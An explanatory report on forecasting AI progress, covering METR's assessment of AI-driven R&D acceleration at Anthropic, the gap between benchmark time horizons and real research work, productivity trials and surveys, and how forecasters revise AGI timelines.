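On any one measure, however, several of the upward-bending curves fit about equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve affects the forecast, because two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its present pace, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that it will keep getting faster.

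A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML V2. The benchmark allows few attempts and no tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that setting, which may be why progress on it did not speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to grade.

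The reasoning split also relies partly on hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and before then nobody had data to fit the second trend line. The split is therefore more useful for describing the acceleration than for predicting it. It also doesn't isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer at about the same time.

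All of this concerns a speed-up that began in 2024, and the public ECI record shows little sign of another. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. An error of one point in either score would account for the difference between the two rates.

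### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Claude Mythos Preview was above the trend when it appeared in April 2026, but it was unclear whether it was a one-off. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written that spring, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, catching up with rivals, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier Claude models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Todd wanted to see whether the next one or two big models would also be above the trend.

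METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, followed eleven weeks of access to the company's data, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and records of how much code the whole company and some of its research teams produced. They also held about fifteen interviews with key employees. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. The blogger thezvi quotes much of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that improves AI).

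According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR worked from these records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It kept control of its methods and conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

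The new evidence included three models that Anthropic was using only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the date most employees got access.

METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models had earlier gained about 15.5 points a year, so the new rate is about 29 points a year. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic "appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before.

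METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. Those who held this view would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### How firm the 1.9 is

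In April, Anthropic had fitted its own lines to the AECI with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and also got a factor of 1.9. If Mythos had been a one-off jump, later models should have lowered that estimate. Mythos was about five points above the old trend in the April fit. If progress had then returned to the old rate, the average gain from November 2025 to mid-October 2026 would have been about 21 points a year, only 1.35 times the earlier rate. METR had another half a year of models and still got 1.9. Brinsa likewise reports that the newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

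The later models do not support the steepest reading of Mythos, though. Anthropic's other fit, with the break at Opus 4.6, gave a 4.3-fold rise in the rate. Around that time, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if time horizons doubled every month, AI would handle tasks that take a person 300 years by mid-2027. Under a standard model of AI progress, a superhuman AI researcher, able to do all AI research, would arrive by about February 2027. The post warned that the doubling time would probably not stay constant. At 67 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 34 points between April and October, compared with about 15 at METR's rate.

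Toby Ord's view falls between a single jump and a full doubling. He thinks Mythos got a one-off boost from its much larger training run, and that without this boost the line is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also gives Buck Shlegeris's answer that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted. That is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but it doesn't help outsiders choose between 1.4 and 1.9.

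The confidence interval covers errors in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the construction of the index. The index relies on estimates of how difficult its tasks are, and few models have solved the hardest ones. A different assumption about the spread of difficulty can stretch or compress the top of the scale, where all the recent models are. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under such alternatives, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez says that almost every version of the analysis gave roughly a doubling. The evidence seems to favour a substantial acceleration, but the bottom of the range would mean hardly any.

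The size of the acceleration also depends on the comparison period. METR concedes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). One possible reason is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only in February 2025, so nearly a year at the start of METR's baseline contains none. If reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others, as Epoch AI found, part of Anthropic's acceleration could be a delayed version of the 2024 acceleration. But Anthropic had been releasing reasoning models for eight months before its progress sped up, so their late introduction can't easily explain the timing.

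Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with Anthropic's earlier ones. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

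### What caused it

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the steeper trend. Anthropic could still have been adding compute, but the old trend already included steady compute growth. Compute could have made the trend steeper only if its growth rate had risen, and METR found that it had not.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have contributed. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, however, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a best guess of about 80%.

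If that means 80% of the extra progress, and the rate has doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate. AI would account for the rise from 1.2 to 2, making research about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The argument that forecasts run too slow depends on this feedback. But the 80% is a subjective estimate, much of the reasoning behind it is secret, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

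The published evidence for AI's role is mostly staff accounts and the timing of the change. The line turned upwards in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers said they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more of them. One said people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The staff described AI mainly as an assistant, with early signs of more independent work in several parts of model training.

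Anthropic researchers' estimates of their own productivity are much harder to use. In February, their median estimate was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The average estimate for Mythos Preview was four times. In October, staff who voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

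A large productivity gain for one person can produce only a small gain for the company. In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that productivity had risen to about 1.6 times its earlier level, not four times. Todd calculated that this would make progress only 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic expected even a fourfold rise in productivity to less than double the rate of progress.

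METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously limit progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says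 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

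The exact factor matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at two years of progress in one year. The company plans to have strong protection against theft of its models and close monitoring of its AI development before it reaches that threshold. A company near such a threshold has a reason to prefer a figure just below two.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's assessment of these risks in a May review of the company's February risk report. It said that a survey of staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could fully automate research.

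The estimates published or disclosed since August have been close to the threshold, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| Document | Estimated speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version of that report | Just below 2, though possibly above it |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
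| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's analysis of the AECI, November | 1.9 |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer unreleased models. Anthropic thought its private central estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to KSL, METR still concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

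Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since changed its position and now states, in the latest filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the line, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. This agrees with METR's conclusion, but outsiders still don't have the missing evidence.

### Why public and internal records can differ

The public ECI record can rise at a steady rate even while Anthropic's rate of progress doubles, partly because the record follows whichever company has the best model. Suppose the leader is at 150 and gains 15 points a year, while a rival at 143 starts gaining 29. The rival needs half a year to catch up, and until then the record keeps rising at 15 points a year.

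Totals across companies can mislead in the opposite direction. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company earns 10 and triples every year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 11 to 40 to 190. The total's annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold, although neither company has sped up. Showing that the whole field sped up therefore requires separate growth figures for several companies.

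Delays before release can also hide a faster rate if they grow. If Anthropic always released its models four months after its staff began using them, the public would see the same acceleration four months later. But if the delay grew from two months to six over a year, the public would see only eight months of progress in that time, and a rate of 29 points would look like 19. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at released models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump, after which progress returned to the old rate, but the internal models make that hard to maintain.

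The indices probably contain different tasks as well. Todd could not get a clear explanation, but his best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more programming and long tasks for agents, while Epoch AI's depends more on difficult mathematics at the top of the scale. If so, and if Anthropic's models are improving fastest at programming, they would gain more on Anthropic's index than on Epoch AI's. Both indices consist mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR does not know how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

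METR notes that progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. An index can miss progress on the hardest problems, or overstate progress if developers train for the kinds of task it contains.

### What would settle the question

The most direct check would be independent tests of Anthropic's internal models, once the company releases them or their successors. The public ECI would rise from GPT-6 Astra's 167 to about 175 by March 2027 if it kept gaining 15 points a year, and to about 182 if that rate doubled. A seven-point difference would be noticeable, but one unusually large model could produce it, so scores would have to keep rising at the faster rate for several releases to show that progress had sped up.

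Anthropic's rate of progress after it takes a clear lead would help test whether it was only catching up. A company that is copying or rediscovering what its rivals know should slow down once it reaches the front. If Anthropic kept gaining 29 points a year after that, catching up could not be the explanation.

OpenAI and Google could settle more by giving an outside group the same series that METR used, with each model's score, its training compute and the date staff began using it. A similar break at all three companies would point to a shared cause, such as AI's help with research, while a break at Anthropic alone would point to something particular to that company. The evaluators would also need harder tasks, including some without a clear right answer. On 20 November METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,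 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

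## Whether benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work

A forecaster can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about how much work AI can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, notes that AI systems could not yet reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact".

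According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, posts that share METR's chart usually imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. That doesn't follow from the chart alone, because it also depends on how long a task the same models can handle in a real workplace, and on whether that length grows as fast as the one METR measures.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that AI's gains on benchmarks and its gains in ordinary work are very far apart. He doesn't distrust exponential trends in general. The introduction to his *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), a sceptical essay on self-improving AI, credits him with predicting the solar and battery booms long before most people understood them. Two months later, his *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared projections based on METR's chart with records of AI's performance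 inside two AI companies.

The projections start from METR's 80% horizons, which rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI.

The records come from the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly success rates for research tasks of different lengths that its staff had given to agents. Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart, covering only one period, when it released its Gemini Argon model. On 18 November OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method.

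From these records, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projected horizons are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by more than a hundredfold. Projecting too far accounts for only part of the gap, because the four hours that METR measured for Mythos is 15 times the OpenAI figure.

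Naam's 16-minute figure is higher than the one OpenAI's data give directly. He adjusted the direct figure upward because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The two kinds of horizon are also measured differently. METR times people on most of its tasks and uses a program to mark the results. OpenAI estimates both the time a person would have needed and the success rates. OpenAI's definition of success also seems to have changed. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that, in the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents complete "on their own", so combining them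 with the September figures into one trend would be misleading.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, also breaks the results down by kind of work. The table combines the report's figures with two more from a Russian news article about it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
| --- | --- |
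| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

A single horizon for "research tasks" averages over these differences, so it will be a poor guide for a team that mostly does one kind of work, even if Naam's average is correct.

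### Constant and widening gaps

A benchmark trend can still be useful when there is a large gap between benchmarks and real work. In the invented series below, the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, and the horizon on real work starts at a sixteenth of it.

| Month | Benchmark horizon | Real work, constant gap | Real work, widening gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
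| 4 | 16 hours | 1 hour | 42 minutes |
| 8 | 32 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 12 | 64 hours | 4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 16 | 128 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |

If the gap is constant, real work is always 16 months behind the benchmark, so a forecaster who knows this can extend the benchmark trend and add 16 months to every date. In the last column, the horizon on real work doubles only every eight months, so the delay keeps getting longer. By month 16, the benchmark horizon is 64 times the one on real work, which doesn't reach eight hours until month 32.

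The gap here is a ratio. With a constant ratio, the difference in hours grows from 7.5 at the start to 120 at the end, so a chart on a linear scale can make a constant gap seem to widen.

If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months, a constant 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 20 months. Naam accepts this reasoning but claims that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew "dramatically more slowly" from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would imply. Google's chart covers only one period and can't show growth, so his claim rests on four months of data from one company.

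### What OpenAI's success rates imply

OpenAI's published summary covers a slightly longer period. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can use METR's formula to turn these rates into rough horizons by treating every task in the shorter group as 2.8 hours long and every task in the longer group as 5.7 hours long.

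| | March | October | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article. By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon should have grown 3.8-fold in these seven months. The rough estimate is 1.3-fold, which supports Naam's view that the gap widened. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. So whether AI at work is keeping up with the benchmarks depends a good deal on how reliable it has to be.

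The 80% horizons are sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because neither group's rate was above 46% and so the formula has to extrapolate to much shorter tasks. If the October rates were 45% and 36% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be nine minutes, and if they were 47% and 34%, it would be 25 minutes. The benchmark estimates are also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

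Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from what researchers choose to delegate. Success rates would rise without better models if researchers learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, but the rates would understate the improvement if researchers responded to better models by delegating messier jobs. We can't tell from the published rates which effect is larger. Testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks would remove this problem.

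### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, while someone who already knows the software may be up to ten times as fast. An AI that does a "ten-hour" METR task might therefore save such an expert only one hour. Naam acknowledges this, and says the *AI 2027* team also expected a large difference between benchmark times and real ones. Dividing his gaps by ten leaves 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. But the difference in programmers' speed should stay roughly the same from one model to the next, so it can't easily explain why the gap would widen.

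Automatic marking is a more likely cause of a widening gap. Lee contrasts benchmark tasks, which are well defined and easy to check, with workplace tasks, where it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can shift halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Reinforcement learning also works best on the kind of tasks found in benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than ability at other work.

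METR tried to test this in its report of 20 November, for which Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article from MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in late 2026, but one round of tests can't show whether it is growing.

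OpenAI's data fit this explanation only partly. Between August and October, its agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If only ease of checking mattered, software tasks would probably have the highest success rate. The communication tasks may have been shorter, or easier to pass with a mediocre answer.

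Models may also remember parts of a benchmark. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models given only a bug's description name the faulty file far more often in the projects that SWE-bench uses than in other projects. This suggests that they saw the benchmark's code during training, an advantage they don't have with a company's private code.

Missing context makes the 80% horizon especially short. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and its success rate falls with task length as is typical in METR's data, so its 80% horizon is about 2.4 hours. Now suppose that 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, whatever their length, because they depend on a conversation the model never saw or a file it can't open. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which it does only for tasks of up to about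 half an hour. If 20% were impossible, it would have to succeed on every possible task to reach 80%.

This could explain why OpenAI's 50% horizon seems to have grown much faster than its 80% horizon. Task length causes fewer failures as models improve, but a better model still can't read a file it has no access to. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous and impossible tasks should remove part of this effect. Companies can also reduce it without a better model by giving agents access to more documents and writing clearer instructions.

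### Checking the work and learning to use it

Someone usually has to check an agent's work, even when the agent has succeeded. According to Infobae, OpenAI's staff complain that agents produce "AI slop" and lack research taste. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent has failed, the person does the whole task alone. At the 23% success rate OpenAI reported for March, the average time falls only from three hours to 2.8. At October's 46% it falls to 2.1 hours, and at 92% it would fall to 0.7. Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% raises the time saved from 6% to 29%. The time spent checking offsets most of the benefit when the success rate is low, so the benefit can then grow faster than the success rate as agents improve.

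Benchmark comparisons often leave out the cost of the human work needed to use a model. OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written and graded by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Margondai and colleagues report that graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human experts' in just under half of cases, about three times as often as for the 2024 generation. But they object to the popular claim that models do such work a hundred times faster and more cheaply, because that comparison includes only the cost of running the model. Someone still has to specify the task, check the result and fit it into the rest of the work.

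Slow adoption also keeps benchmark gains from reaching the economy. By late 2025, 21% of American workers said AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. Slow adoption can't explain much of the gap at OpenAI, where staff have early access to the newest models and use them constantly. In October, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay. Each researcher's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per day, up from half an eight-hour day in May.

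An agent that fails half the time can still be useful, because a researcher can run several at once and discard the failures. This may explain why people rely so heavily on tools with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, its computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power. The choices were hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents, but their answers suggest that the 80% horizon understates how useful agents are to people who can check their work.

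Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but more experiments don't necessarily mean more progress. The researchers also had more computing power by then, so agents may account for only part of the increase. Researchers still rarely used agents for high-level planning, so planning could come to limit what the extra experiments achieve.

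### Trials and surveys of people at work

Another way to measure AI's effect is to test whether people get more done with it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers, who worked on some tasks with AI tools and on others without. They took 19% longer with AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports this result alongside the rising time horizons of the same period. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, which means they thought it had made them roughly 20% faster.

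The trial shows that work can be slower with AI even when the AI scores well on benchmarks and its users are enthusiastic. It is a poor guide to late 2026, though, because it was small and the tools are much better now. METR has since run another trial covering late 2025, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how AI "accelerates software developers". Such trials are becoming harder to run because, as AI improves, working without it adds more effort to each comparison. The choice of tasks also affects the results, since people take on different work once AI makes some of it easier.

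Surveys are cheaper and can cover more kinds of work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work was. The median answer for speed was threefold. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

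How much AI speeds up work can differ a lot from how much value it adds. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken two days, but the chart adds little value if the project hardly needed it. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for progress in AI research, although people find it harder to judge.

In answer to one of the questions about value, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR's 50% horizons grew far more between March 2025 and March 2026, from about an hour to 12 hours. But comparing the two doesn't measure the gap in Naam's sense. A person's output can rise slowly while the length of task an agent can handle rises quickly, since much of a working week consists of meetings, decisions and other things the agent doesn't do.

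The answers are also probably too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed sent a reply, so the sample is also unlikely to be typical. Anthropic's internal polls, in which staff reported a twelvefold gain, had similar weaknesses and less careful questions.

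Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but part of that difference may be real, because most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more by itself. Only METR's trial of 16 developers used both methods on the same people. METR suggests that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual workers. It also wants to repeat its own survey with the same participants, which would let it compare the gain they expect for March 2027 with the gain they report then.

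## How forecasters revise their views after a surprise

A forecaster who has been badly wrong has to decide how much to change their view. Bayes' rule gives an exact way to do this, but AI forecasters found it hard to apply in 2025 and 2026.

### How far a surprise should move a belief

The rule is Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and a result R,

P(H given R) = P(H) × P(R given H) / P(R)

P(H), called the prior, is the probability the forecaster gave the hypothesis before seeing the result. P(R given H) is how likely the result was if the hypothesis is true. P(R) is how likely the forecaster thought the result was, taking every hypothesis into account.

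In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI progress has become much faster. If it has, the next model has a 30% chance of reaching some very high score. Whether or not progress has sped up, the forecaster gives that score a 4% chance overall. The model reaches it, so the forecaster should raise the probability of faster progress from 10% to 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.04, or 75%.

A surprise should change a forecaster's mind only to the extent that one hypothesis predicted it better than the others did. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 10% chance and ordinary progress a 90% chance, then sees a test score that she had given a 4% chance overall. If she thought fast progress would produce such a score 30% of the time, it accounts for three of the four percentage points. Ordinary progress accounts for the other point, so she must have thought it would produce such a score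 only about 1.1% of the time. Under that assumption, her belief in fast progress should rise from 10% to 75%. If the true figure for ordinary progress were 5%, her belief should rise only to 40%. If the score had a 4% chance under both hypotheses, it would be just as surprising, but her belief should stay at 10%.

The 1.1% is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A high score can come from a flawed test, a new harness or an unusually large training run, and a forecaster who forgets these possibilities will revise their view too much.

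If the model had missed the score, the forecaster's belief in fast progress should have fallen slightly, from 10% to 7.3%. Beforehand, the forecaster saw a 4% chance of a rise to 75% and a 96% chance of a fall to 7.3%, and the weighted average of the two is the original 10%. In general, today's probability should equal the weighted average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, because anyone who expects to be more convinced tomorrow already has a reason to be more convinced today.

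### Reading a run of revisions

A forecaster whose revisions keep going the same way may be reacting too little to each piece of news, but a single run of such revisions is weak evidence of this. In the example, belief usually falls by less than three points and occasionally jumps by 65, so someone who waits for several such results will normally make a series of small downward revisions even if they make no mistakes.

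Most AI forecasters publish a median date for a milestone instead of a probability, which makes their revisions harder to interpret. Someone who thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years from January 2026 has a median of January 2031. If a year passes without it and nothing else changes, the median moves to July 2031. Small moves to later dates are therefore normal as long as the milestone hasn't arrived, so repeated moves to earlier dates are stronger evidence of under-reaction than repeated moves to later ones.

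In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for both kinds of error. It compares movement with the reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when the person is certain. For someone who follows Bayes' theorem, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Both are 0.0176 in the example above.

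| Successive probabilities | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 80%, 50%, 80%, 50% | 0.36 | 0 |

Moving from 50% to certainty in small steps suggests under-reaction, because the person's probabilities moved too little for the certainty gained. If the probabilities swing back and forth and end where they began, they have moved a lot without any gain in certainty, which suggests over-reaction. Even for someone who updates correctly, movement and certainty gained are equal only on average, so the test needs many series of probabilities. Most AI forecasters have published only a handful of dates for events that haven't happened yet, which is too little data for the test.

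### The AI Futures Project's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland have kept an unusually full record of their revisions. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

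Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. He had initially chosen a late date partly because he thought the field attracted people who expected AGI soon. In July 2022 he wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", and moved his median to 2050. It then moved another 19 years earlier in under three years, so he had probably reacted too little in 2022.

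During 2025 both men moved to later dates, and in 2026 they moved back.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Much of the move to later dates came from work on their forecasting model. In July 2025, Lifland cited corrections to the model, along with METR's trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers. That December, a new version of the model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says a significant reason was lower expectations of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

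Newspapers reported this as a delay to AI catastrophe. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years from 2027. The AI Futures Project objected that this and similar articles compared the wrong numbers. In April 2025, the forecasters had considered 2027 the single most likely year, not the median. Still, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years, so the newspapers had the size of the change roughly right.

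In April 2026 the two forecasters reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had also shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

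Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder would need. He had thought it must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months. The lower requirement may be right, but it is a judgement that a chart of time horizons can't confirm.

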